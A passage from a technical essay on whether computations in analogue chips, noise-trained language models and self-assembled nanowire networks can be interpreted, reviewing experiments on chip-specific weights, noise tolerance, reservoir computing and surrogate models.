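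The two-device column shows how weights can come to fit only one chip. If a learning program keeps adjusting the column's settings until the output is right, it will settle on about 9.62 and 19.42, because the errors of 4 and 3 per cent turn these into 10 and 20. An engineer then copies the settings to a second chip, where the same two devices come out 5 and 2 per cent too low and the output is 3.73 microamps, nearly 7 per cent below the right answer. The original settings of 10 and 20 would have given 3.86 microamps, only 3.5 per cent too low, so adapting the weights to the first chip made them worse for the second.

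In this example, an engineer could measure both chips and convert one set of weights into the other. Hinton's argument concerns hardware that nobody has measured so thoroughly. Engineers could still pass on what such a device has learned by training a new device to reproduce the old one's answers while the old one still works.

Interpretability researchers therefore can't work out the computation from a list of weights alone. Someone who read 9.62 and 19.42 in a file would predict the wrong output for both chips. But the algorithm need not be mortal too. A learning program on the second chip would settle on about 10.53 and 20.41, and both chips would then multiply by 10 and 20 and add the results. They would run the same algorithm with different stored weights, much as crabs with different ion channels produce similar rhythms.

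Kleiner points out two ways to read Hinton's idea. Either a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer does not fully know, or the hardware does something that no conventional program could do. Only the second reading would put the computation beyond any digital description. On the first, somebody could in principle measure whatever the programmer does not know, such as the unidentified quantity in Thompson's circuit.

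Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, develop the idea into a theory of brain-like machines whose behaviour depends on keeping themselves in existence. They also argue that mortal computation would save energy. In a conventional computer, moving data between a processor and separate memory chips uses nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on the data, and a machine that computes inside its memory avoids most of that energy use. This is a good argument for analogue arrays, but it does not show that the weights have to be mortal, because an array saves the same energy whether its weights suit one chip or many.

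A stronger link between efficiency and mortality is that precise analogue circuits need more power and area. Büchel and colleagues note that both grow exponentially with precision. Cheap, efficient chips will therefore be imprecise, and a network must either adapt to the errors of one chip or learn to tolerate errors in general.

### Learning with the chip in the loop

Engineers can adapt a network to one chip by including the chip in the training. Backpropagation relies on equations, and nobody has exact ones for a noisy physical device. In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Logan Wright and colleagues got round this with *physics-aware training*. They ran the physical system forwards to get its real output, then used a digital model of the system to calculate how to change the settings. The model can be approximate because they measured the remaining error on the real device after every change.

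In *DelGrad*, Göltz, Weber and colleagues (2024) divided the work similarly on BrainScaleS-2, a chip with 512 analogue neuron circuits. The chip ran a spiking network, and an ordinary computer used the recorded spike times to calculate changes to the weights and to the delays between neurons. The chip has no circuits for adjustable delays, so the researchers used spare neurons that repeat each spike after a set time.

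The task was to say which of three regions of a yin-yang symbol a point lies in. The point's coordinates determined the times of the input spikes, and the first output neuron to fire gave the answer. To find out where errors came from, Göltz and colleagues measured the chip's imperfections and added them to a simulation one at a time. The table shows the median percentage of wrong answers for networks with 30 hidden neurons. Each row includes the imperfections in the rows above it, except the last, which gives the real chip's results.

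| Condition | Weights and delays trained | Only weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal simulation | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| Training settings used for the chip | 4.15 | 8.15 |
| 6-bit weights | 5.05 | 9.60 |
| Fixed-pattern noise | 5.60 | 9.70 |
| Trial-to-trial noise | 7.90 | 12.50 |
| Random variation in the delays | 9.30 | – |
| Real chip | 7.40 | 13.95 |

Fixed-pattern noise added about half a percentage point to the error in one kind of network and a tenth of a point in the other, while trial-to-trial noise added 2.3 and 2.8 points respectively. The networks could probably learn to compensate for the fixed-pattern noise, because the simulation gave each neuron an error that stayed the same throughout training, but not for the trial-to-trial noise, which changed with every batch of examples. However, the results varied a good deal between runs, and how much error each imperfection added may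 depend on the order in which the researchers introduced them.

The largest step for the networks without delays, almost 5 points, came from how the training settings were chosen, not from analogue physics. In software, Göltz and colleagues could tune the settings for each network separately. The chip can run only one experiment at a time, so there they had to choose one compromise group of settings for all the networks.

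Some trial-to-trial noise is also harder to average away than the two-device example implies. Göltz and colleagues report that part of it changes so slowly that it looks like a fixed error during a single experiment. A researcher who took 100 readings in quick succession would find that they agreed, and might wrongly conclude that the noise had gone. Noise also affects some spike times more than others. A slightly higher threshold hardly delays a spike if the neuron's voltage is rising steeply, but can delay it a great deal if the voltage is rising slowly.

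These results show that learning can compensate for much of a chip's fixed-pattern noise, but not how the trained weights would perform on another chip with a different pattern of errors. We would need to know that to call the weights mortal.

### Moving a network without retraining

In an older experiment, Petrovici, Schroeder and colleagues (2017, *Robustness from structure*) went in the other direction, from software to a chip. They trained a spiking network in simulation to recognise six of the ten handwritten digits in images shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels, then transferred its weights to an analogue chip called Spikey without further training. The network classified 86.6 per cent of the 120 test images correctly in an ideal simulation and 80.7 per cent on the chip, a difference of about seven images.

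Most of that loss probably came from storing the weights digitally. Spikey stores each weight with 4 bits, and in simulation this rounding alone caused a loss of about 5.6 points. Transmission delays, slow neurons and random variation in how long neurons took to recover after a spike each caused a smaller loss. Petrovici and colleagues attribute this robustness to the network's layers. Each neuron in the middle layer receives signals from 144 pixels and only six output neurons, so the steady input from the image outweighs any badly timed signals from the output neurons.

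The transfer depended partly on the hardware. Only the middle layer ran on the chip, and Petrovici and colleagues chose the 50 neuron circuits that responded best to test signals. When they tested 38 of these one at a time, two did no better than guessing, yet the whole network still worked. An explanation of the middle layer could therefore hold for the network even though it was wrong about those two circuits.

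Kirby, Ribar and Sepulchre (2021), in *Reliability of Event Timing in Silicon Neurons*, studied trial-to-trial noise in a single analogue neuron on a circuit board. They recorded its response to the same input 25 times, waiting between 30 seconds and two minutes after each recording so that noise and temperature changes could have an effect. When the input was constant and just strong enough to make the neuron fire, the spike times soon drifted apart from trial to trial. When the input fluctuated in exactly the same way each time, the spikes came at nearly the same times in every trial.

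The difference depends on what sets the time of each spike. With a constant input, the neuron's own rhythm determines when it fires, so small timing errors can add up from one spike to the next. With a fluctuating input, the neuron fires when the input pushes it over its threshold, and earlier errors matter much less. The threshold limits the build-up of timing errors, roughly as a logic gate does for voltage errors. Kirby and colleagues found the same contrast in bursts of spikes and in a pair of neurons that inhibit each other. An explanation that predicts spike times can therefore work for one kind of input and fail for another on the same circuit. All the trials used one board, so they don't measure how much two boards would differ.

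Learning on the device itself adds another source of error, because each change to a weight is also imprecise. In *Sequence learning in a spiking neuronal network with memristive synapses*, Bouhadjar, Siegel and colleagues (2022) simulated a network that learned sequences using memory devices as connections. They modelled separate random errors for changing a conductance and for reading it. The simulated network still learned its sequences despite these errors and differences between devices.

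### Language models that tolerate noise

The alternative to adapting a network to one chip is to train it to work on any such chip. Büchel and colleagues at IBM did this with two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They assumed a machine that multiplies by fixed weights in analogue arrays and does everything else digitally. They tested the models in simulation, basing the programming noise on measurements from a real chip with 64 arrays, and repeated each test with ten different random draws.

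During training, the program added new random errors to the weights every time the network ran. The typical error was 2 to 3 per cent of the largest weight feeding the same output. The program also limited how large any weight could grow. If one weight is far larger than the rest, the others fall at the low end of the conductance range, where noise is greatest relative to the signal. For these models, limiting the weights helped even more than adding noise. The original models generated the training text, and the new versions learned to match the originals' predictions for it.

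The table compares the original and noise-trained versions. The average covers nine benchmarks, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are percentages, and the last column gives the spread across the ten draws. The noise-trained versions were also subject to 8-bit rounding at the edges of the arrays.

| Model | Average, no noise | Average, with noise | GSM8K, no noise | GSM8K, with noise |
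|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 70.03 | 62.02 | 79.91 | 58.48 ± 8.10 |
| Phi-3-mini, noise-trained | 68.44 | 66.22 | 76.19 | 71.35 ± 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 45.49 | 35.68 | 45.79 | 22.59 ± 1.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, noise-trained | 43.22 | 40.91 | 36.32 | 30.75 ± 1.36 |

Noise-trained Phi-3-mini scored 3.8 points lower on average than the original model without noise, and Llama scored 4.6 points lower. The spread of scores matters as much as the averages for explaining these models, because each random draw represents another copy of the same network. Copies of the original Phi-3-mini varied widely in their mathematics scores, while copies of the noise-trained version scored almost the same. However, noise training lowered Llama's mathematics score by more than 9 points even without noise.

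Noise also reduced the original Phi-3-mini's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 82 to 73.3 per cent. The noise-trained version's rate fell only from 81.5 to 80.7 per cent. An explanation of refusal based on the original digital model might therefore give wrong predictions for some of its analogue copies.

Preparing a network for one kind of error does not necessarily prepare it for another. Büchel and colleagues tested a version of Phi-3-mini that had been adjusted for 4-bit rounding after training. Analogue noise cut its average score from 63.30 to 28.71. But the noise-trained version still averaged 66.64 when they rounded its weights to 4 bits, as they might for a digital chip.

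This tolerance has limits. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports results for a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, after training with 6.7 per cent noise. On a test of common sense, the model scored 78.91 per cent without noise, 75.34 per cent with 4 per cent noise and 67.71 per cent with 6.7 per cent noise.

The algorithm a model uses to generate text also affects how much damage noise does. Most language models never revise a token once they have written it, so early mistakes carry forward. A diffusion language model starts with a masked text and refines it over several rounds. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined software with measurements on a cluster of 16 analogue chips, and found that diffusion models could tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as models that never revise tokens.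 The advantage seems to come from committing to each token later. Their analysis ruled out errors averaging out over the rounds, which would not be expected if the weights' errors stay the same from round to round.

### Portable weights or mortal ones

Noise training favours portable computations for the same reason that Thompson wanted to test each evolved circuit on about ten chips. If the errors change every time the network runs, relying on any particular error doesn't help, so the network has to learn something that works across the whole range of errors. The result may still depend on physical properties that all the chips share, such as the greater relative noise at low conductances, but an explanation can include those without referring to a particular chip. *Memory Is All You Need* likewise describes retraining with noise as something engineers do once, for models that suit many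 devices.

Training with one chip in the loop rewards anything that works on that chip, but the resulting algorithm can still be ordinary. In the two-device column, training produced ordinary multiplication with unusual settings, and Göltz and colleagues roughly reproduced their chip's error rate in a simulation based on measured noise. Thompson's circuit shows that a search can also find effects that nobody can model. The difference may lie in how much freedom the search has. Engineers designed BrainScaleS-2's neurons to follow a known equation, and training could adjust only their weights and delays.

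Companies probably prefer portable weights, since they would rather train a model once than once for every chip they sell. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, leave a language model's original weights fixed on the arrays and train a much smaller set of additional weights to cope with a new task and the hardware's flaws. Engineers could compromise by training these additional weights separately for each chip, so that only the small set would be tied to one device.

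### Testing an explanation on an analogue copy

None of the experiments described here took an explanation found in a digital network and tested it on an analogue copy. Büchel and colleagues compared benchmark scores, but Duan found with rounding that a model can keep its score while its internal features change. The closest evidence comes from 4-bit digital models, because Büchel and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding lowered their noise-trained models' scores about as much as analogue noise did. Zhou and colleagues found that an explanation of how a model recalls facts still held approximately at 4 bits.

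The test would be feasible on the kind of machine that Büchel and colleagues assume. Activations pass between its arrays as digital numbers, so a researcher could record and overwrite them as on a GPU. Repeated runs would average out the trial-to-trial noise, but each copy of the weights also has its own fixed errors. To check that the explanation holds for the model in general, the researcher would have to write the weights to several chips, or several times to one chip. The test would be harder on the design in *ROMER*, which also stores some of the attention mechanism's intermediate results as conductances, because a researcher who patched one of those results could not set it exactly.

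Modular addition would be a good first case, because its rival algorithms should lead to different errors. A pizza network's signal on a circle is already weak for pairs such as (21, 50), which lie almost opposite each other, so a little noise could spoil it. An analogue copy of the network should therefore make mistakes most often on pairs whose signals are weak on several circles. An analogue copy of a clock network should not show this pattern.

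## Self-assembled nanowire networks: computing with wiring that nobody designed

Engineers design an analogue chip's wiring and know where every device is, although the devices vary from copy to copy. A nanowire network's wiring forms by *self-organisation*, meaning that it arises from local physical interactions, without a plan. If ignoring the material ever prevents people from explaining what hardware computes, it should do so here.

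### How the network forms and changes

For *In materia reservoir computing with a fully memristive architecture* (2022), Milano, Pedretti and colleagues made a network by placing a 20-microlitre drop of alcohol containing silver nanowires on a piece of insulated silicon 12 mm square. The wires settled in a random tangle. Each was 115 nanometres thick and 20 to 50 micrometres long, with a polymer coating 1 to 2 nanometres thick.

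Where two wires cross, the coating separates their silver cores, so at first little current flows. A voltage across the junction drives silver ions through the coating, and they form a metal filament that joins the wires. When the voltage stops, the filament gradually dissolves. The junctions' memory lasts milliseconds to seconds, according to *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025). A *memristor* is a component like this, whose resistance depends on its past inputs.

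Large voltages can also change the film permanently. Heat from the current may break a wire, and a new filament can then form across the gap. Caravelli and colleagues call changing an existing junction *reweighting* and creating a new connection *rewiring*. Rewiring permanently changes how current spreads through the film.

The junctions affect one another because the voltages along any path between two electrodes must add up to the voltage applied. In *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues (2021) simulated a network of 100 wires and 261 junctions, in which the shortest path between the electrodes had nine junctions. A filament grew when the voltage across its junction exceeded 0.01 V and shrank when it fell below 0.005 V. Once a junction began to conduct, it took a smaller share of the voltage and its neighbours took more,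 so they could begin to conduct too. When the applied voltage exceeded 0.09 V, a complete path formed and the network's conductance rose about a thousandfold.

In the same simulation, a film's conductance at a given voltage depends on its history. At 0.06 V, a network that starts with no filaments cannot complete a path, so its conductance stays low. But if a higher voltage has already created a path, each of the path's nine junctions receives about 0.0067 V, which is enough to stop the filaments shrinking and keep the conductance high.

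### Training only the readout

Engineers have no practical way to set thousands of junctions one at a time. They usually leave the film untrained and use it for *reservoir computing*. The film, called the reservoir, receives a changing input u(t) and turns it into several signals x(t), which researchers measure as voltages at different electrodes. A separate layer then calculates

y = Wx,

where each output in y is a weighted sum of the signals. Training adjusts only the weights in W.

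XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows how an untrained film can help. No weighted sum of the inputs u₁ and u₂ equals XOR. But if a film supplied their product as a third signal, a readout could compute XOR as u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂. A real film's signals are much more complicated, but some may still depend on combinations of inputs. The signals also depend on recent inputs, so a readout without memory can use information about the past.

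Milano and colleagues tested this on a film with four electrodes. The task was to recognise four patterns, each a four-by-four grid of black or white pixels. Each row went to its own electrode, one column at a time. A white pixel was a 10-millisecond pulse of 5 V, and a black pixel was no pulse. After the last column, the researchers measured three voltages and passed them to a second analogue device, which stored the readout weights as conductances.

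The system classified 18 of the 20 test examples (90 per cent) correctly, compared with 19 (95 per cent) when a computer did the readout. The examples were repeated presentations of the same four patterns, so the experiment shows that the film responds fairly consistently but not that the system can recognise new patterns.

Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023), in *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, tested a real film on a harder task, classifying MNIST handwritten digits. Their device had silver selenide wires and 16 electrodes. They fed each image into one electrode as a series of 784 voltages, one per pixel, each lasting a millisecond. They updated the readout weights after every image instead of after collecting all the signals. The table compares the classification results.

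| Experiment | Film | Electrodes used | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milano and colleagues | Real | 4 | Four simple patterns | 90.0% |
| Milano and colleagues | Simulated | 196 | MNIST | 90.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, one readout electrode | Real | 3 | MNIST | 91.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, five readout electrodes | Real | 7 | MNIST | 93.4% |

These scores do not show how much the film contributed. A linear classifier can reach about 92 per cent on MNIST from the pixels alone. The training method also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues trained the readout on the same signals by ordinary gradient descent, its accuracy was 86.6 per cent with one readout electrode and 91.4 per cent with five.

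A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence that the film retains information. They repeatedly presented handwritten digits in the order 1, 4, 7, 5, 1, 4, 7, 9 and trained a readout to reconstruct an earlier image from the film's conductance during the digits that followed. Part of the success came from the regular order. Both 5 and 9 are followed by 1, 4, 7, and reconstructions of 9 improved sharply when the readout also received the digit after the 7, which differs between the two cases. A readout could infer the 9 from that digit even if the film kept no trace of the 9. But reconstructions got worse when Zhu and colleagues replaced the conductance signals with voltages that responded almost instantly to the input, so the conductance must have carried some useful memory.

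Milano and colleagues also used a simulated film to predict the Mackey-Glass series, which comes from an equation with chaotic solutions. The system fed each prediction back to the film as its next input. The predictions stayed close to the true series for a few hundred steps, then lost its timing but kept its general shape. Work on this kind of task continues, as in *Autonomous Chaotic Time Series Prediction using Physical Neuromorphic Networks* (2026).

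### Avalanches and chaos

Some properties of these films do not depend on the exact wiring. Hochstetter and colleagues studied avalanches, which are bursts of switching with a quiet interval before and after. Near the voltage at which a path first forms, the probability of an avalanche of size S was roughly proportional to

S^(−τ).

When the exponent τ is 2, avalanches ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. In a real film τ was about 2.05, and across 1,000 simulated networks with different random wiring it was about 1.95, so a researcher can predict the statistics of a film's avalanches without a map of its wires.

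Power laws like this are one sign of *criticality*, a state at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. Cultures of real neurons produce similar patterns. But the exponent does not specify what a film computes, just as the 6502's brain-like rhythms did not explain how the chip worked.

Hochstetter and colleagues separately measured how quickly two nearly identical states of a simulated network move apart. A small difference between them grows in proportion to

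e^(λt),

where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent* and t is the time in seconds. Under an input that alternated slowly, at 0.1 cycles per second, λ was −2.6, so small differences shrank to about a thirteenth of their size every second. At 0.85 cycles per second λ was 4.1, and they grew about sixtyfold every second. The same film can therefore be predictable under one input and chaotic under another.

In the simulations, networks near the boundary between order and chaos did best at several tasks. They converted a triangular wave into a square wave with an accuracy of 0.86 and into a wave of twice the frequency with an accuracy of 0.79. Highly ordered networks scored zero at doubling the frequency. Converting the wave to a sine wave was easy and didn't require tuning the network to be near the boundary. If real films behave the same way, engineers will want to run them close to conditions where small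 unmeasured differences make them unpredictable.

### Four obstacles to an explanation

A nanowire film is difficult to explain for four separate reasons, and each has a partial counterpart in an ordinary digital network.

| Obstacle | Nanowire film | Digital network |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown wiring | Nobody planned it or has a full list of junctions | Nobody chose the weights, but a file lists them all |
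| Few readable points | A handful of electrodes for thousands of junctions | Researchers can record every activation |
| Uniqueness | Every drop gives a different network | Training runs differ, but each result can be copied exactly |
| Dependence on history | Past voltages change the junctions and sometimes the wiring | Earlier inputs can matter, but a program can restore the starting state |

The wiring is the easiest of these differences to exaggerate, since interpretability researchers routinely study weights that nobody designed. But they can read those weights, whereas a microscope can show where the wires in a film cross but not the thickness of each coating or the state of each filament. Wires also lie on top of one another, and *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) notes that models often neglect this stacking.

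The small number of electrodes is a more serious limitation. Sixteen electrodes form 120 pairs, so measuring the resistance between every pair gives 120 numbers for a film with thousands of junctions. Many different internal states will produce the same measurements.

Suppose two junctions are connected in series between a pair of electrodes. In one film their resistances are 1 and 3 megaohms, and in another both are 2 megaohms, so the total is 4 megaohms in each. If a researcher applies 0.016 V, the junctions in the first film receive 0.004 and 0.012 V, while those in the second receive 0.008 V each. With the 0.01 V threshold from Hochstetter and colleagues' simulation, a filament grows in the first film but not in the second. The same total resistance can therefore lead to two different next states, so an abstraction map that uses only the total fails. An extra electrode between the junctions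 would reveal the difference, whereas in a digital network researchers can already read any internal value.

Interventions are limited in the same way. Caravelli and colleagues describe experiments in which stimulating one pair of electrodes also changed pathways between other electrodes, because the current redistributed through the film. A researcher can't overwrite the state of one junction while leaving the rest alone, so activation patching has no equivalent here.

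A nanowire film's uniqueness matters more for applying an explanation to other films than for explaining the film itself. Two training runs can also produce digital networks with different circuits, as with the clock and pizza algorithms, but many laboratories can study identical copies of either network. A nanowire film has no copies, so other researchers can only check a finding on the original device or look for the same pattern in different films.

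The effect of history is partly temporary. Milano and colleagues found that their film relaxed after each pattern, and they averaged its response over 30 repetitions. But Hochstetter and colleagues report that a real film is difficult to return to exactly the same state, because its junctions also have long-term memory. Repeated measurements may therefore change the behavior that the researcher wants to measure. A language model's answer also depends on the text before it, but anyone can supply the same text again.

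### The safety question

In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (2023), Can Rager and Kyle Webster raised the concern that such devices could become cheap and efficient enough to run advanced AI. GPUs need precise manufacturing, whereas a laboratory can make a nanowire film from a drop of liquid. Rager and Webster thought that embedding a network of unknown structure in an AI system would make the system much harder to interpret. In the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they added that they knew of no active research on interpretability at the hardware level.

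To make progress, they proposed studying the physics of the films, especially how large groups of junctions switch together, and studying the digital equipment that trains a physical device. They expected engineers to use physics-aware training on nanowire films, and thought the external trainer could serve as a reference for understanding the film.

Rager and Webster also considered the objection that researchers could simulate the hardware on an ordinary computer and interpret the simulation. They replied that large physical systems are often impossible to simulate, and that even an ideal simulation would need new interpretability methods. The first point is stronger, because an ideal simulation would let researchers read, save and change the state of each junction separately, which would remove most of the obstacles in the table. Researchers might still fail to find a short description,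 but that is also the main difficulty with digital networks.

They knew of no interpretability work on spike-based computing, but researchers have since built exact causal models of small spiking networks and used activation patching on a larger one. Progress on nanowires has been mostly in physics. Caravelli and colleagues review models that link the behaviour of single junctions to that of whole networks. *In materia computing with self-organizing neuromorphic networks* (Milano, 2025), an abstract for a 2026 conference, still calls it challenging to understand in detail how the films' electrical properties, dynamics and computation are related. None of the nanowire studies described here proposes an algorithm for a film and tests it by changing the film's internal states.

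### Measuring information

One method is to track information as it moves through a film. *Transfer entropy* measures how much the past of one part helps to predict the future of another, beyond what can be predicted from the second part's own past. *Active information storage* measures how much a part's past helps to predict its own future. In earlier simulations, including those in *Information dynamics in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, Zhu and colleagues found that some parts of a network had richer information dynamics than others during learning tasks. They say that calculating these measures for each part of a physical film is not feasible, because the film has too few electrodes.

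On their real device, they instead measured the *mutual information* between each electrode's voltage and the digit presented, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The total was highest for the digit 1, which the system classified with 98.4 per cent accuracy, and lowest for 5 and 8, which it classified with 89.6 and 89.5 per cent accuracy. The trend was less clear for the other digits.

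An engineer can use this to find which electrodes carry useful signals, but it does not explain how the film produces them. Transfer entropy resembles Granger causality, which was unreliable on the 6502, and both rely on observing the system without disturbing it. In a simulation, a researcher can check such measures by disturbing a junction and seeing whether the parts that seemed to depend on it change.

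### Explaining a stand-in

A *surrogate model* is a digital network trained to imitate a physical device's inputs and outputs. The best-known example comes from another disordered material, silicon with boron atoms scattered through it and charge hopping between them. In *Classification with a Disordered Dopant-Atom Network in Silicon*, Tao Chen and colleagues (2020) applied input voltages to some electrodes and used voltages on others to control how the device responded. They used artificial evolution to find control voltages that made the device act as any two-input logic gate, including XOR.

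In *A Deep-Learning Approach to Realizing Functionality in Nanoelectronic Devices* (2020), Hans-Christian Ruiz Euler and colleagues then replaced much of this trial and error with a model of such a device. They measured the device's outputs for many combinations of voltages and trained a deep network to reproduce them. Because the model was digital, they could calculate how each control voltage affected its output and adjust the voltages by gradient descent. With the resulting settings, the physical device performed the tasks as the model had predicted.

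Surrogates can thus be accurate enough to predict and control a device. Researchers can also use them to find out easily which inputs matter and where the output changes sharply, and these findings apply to the device wherever the surrogate imitates it accurately. But the surrogate's artificial neurons need not correspond to anything in the silicon. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the surrogate is behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. A researcher who found a pizza circuit in a surrogate would have learned one way to produce the device's answers, but the device might use another.

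Milano and colleagues' model of their nanowire film is somewhere between a surrogate and a physical simulation. Each connection follows an equation for how filaments grow and decay, with values fitted to measurements. But the model's connections form a regular grid with random diagonals, while the real film is a tangle. The simulated output voltages still agreed well with the measured ones, so agreement at the electrodes can't show that a model has the right wiring.

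The grid may still be right at a coarser scale. It predicts that a conducting path grows between two stimulated areas and fades afterwards, as experiments have found. A suitable abstraction map might therefore assign a conductance to each region of the film and ignore individual wires. Caravelli and colleagues describe maps of the voltage across a film. Researchers could stimulate the film in a new way and check whether the model predicts both the electrode readings and the voltage map. This would test some of the model's intermediate states, but only at the map's resolution.

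An even coarser description, *mean-field theory*, replaces all the junctions with an average. It can help predict when a network will jump between low and high conductance, but it breaks down near critical states. Distant parts of the film then affect one another strongly, and the average omits differences between junctions that determine what happens next.

A surrogate for a nanowire film also needs a memory, because the same input can give different outputs depending on what came before. Chen and colleagues did not use the changing internal state of their device, so a surrogate could treat it as a fixed function of its voltages. A film's surrogate could become inaccurate after the film rewired itself. If the film were chaotic, the predictions of even a very good surrogate would soon diverge from the film's behavior.

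Some engineers may be content without an explanation. Ganesh (2020), in *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design*, argues for "complexity engineering", in which engineers guide a system's self-organisation and learn to predict and control some of its outputs, even if they can't easily work out how it produces them. That could be enough for a sensor that people can test under all the conditions it will be used in. Doing without an explanation is riskier when a device will receive untested inputs, because that is when an explanation is most useful for predicting failures.

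### Whether the film has an algorithm to find

All of this assumes that the film contains something for interpretability researchers to discover. In a standard reservoir computer, training changes only W, so a researcher would not find a learned method of recognising digits in the film. The film existed before anyone chose the task, and Milano and colleagues point out that several readouts can use the same film for different tasks. According to *Fabrication of Stochastic Ni@PVP Nanowire Networks for Memristive Platforms*, any physical system can serve as a reservoir if it is nonlinear, has many dimensions and a fading memory, and responds differently to different inputs.

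This objection is largely correct for the experiments described here. The readout contains what the system learned, and it is easy to inspect. Milano and colleagues' pattern classifier had only 12 readout weights, apart from constant terms. Even Zhu and colleagues' larger readout, with 39,200 weights, was an ordinary list of numbers on a digital computer.

But the weights mean little without an account of the signals they multiply. In the XOR example, the weight of −2 makes sense only to someone who knows that the third signal is the product of the inputs. That multiplication is a step in the system's algorithm, even though the film did not learn it. An explanation of a nanowire classifier would have to describe which features of the input each electrode's voltage tracks, and for how long. It need not mention silver, since any material that supplied the same signals would work with the same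 readout. A different film, though, would produce different signals, and engineers would have to retrain the readout.

The objection also weakens if the film changes during a task. *Dynamic Reservoir Computing with Physical Neuromorphic Networks* (2025) points out that the internal weights of a standard software reservoir are fixed, while the corresponding weights in a physical network are conductances, which evolve over time. Caravelli and colleagues describe stimulation patterns that left lasting traces in a film's pathways, and they regard associative learning within the material as a second approach alongside reservoir computing. Rager and Webster knew of no training algorithm that worked only by reweighting and rewiring. If engineers develop one, the film will hold part of what the system has learned, and inspecting the readout will no longer reveal all of it.
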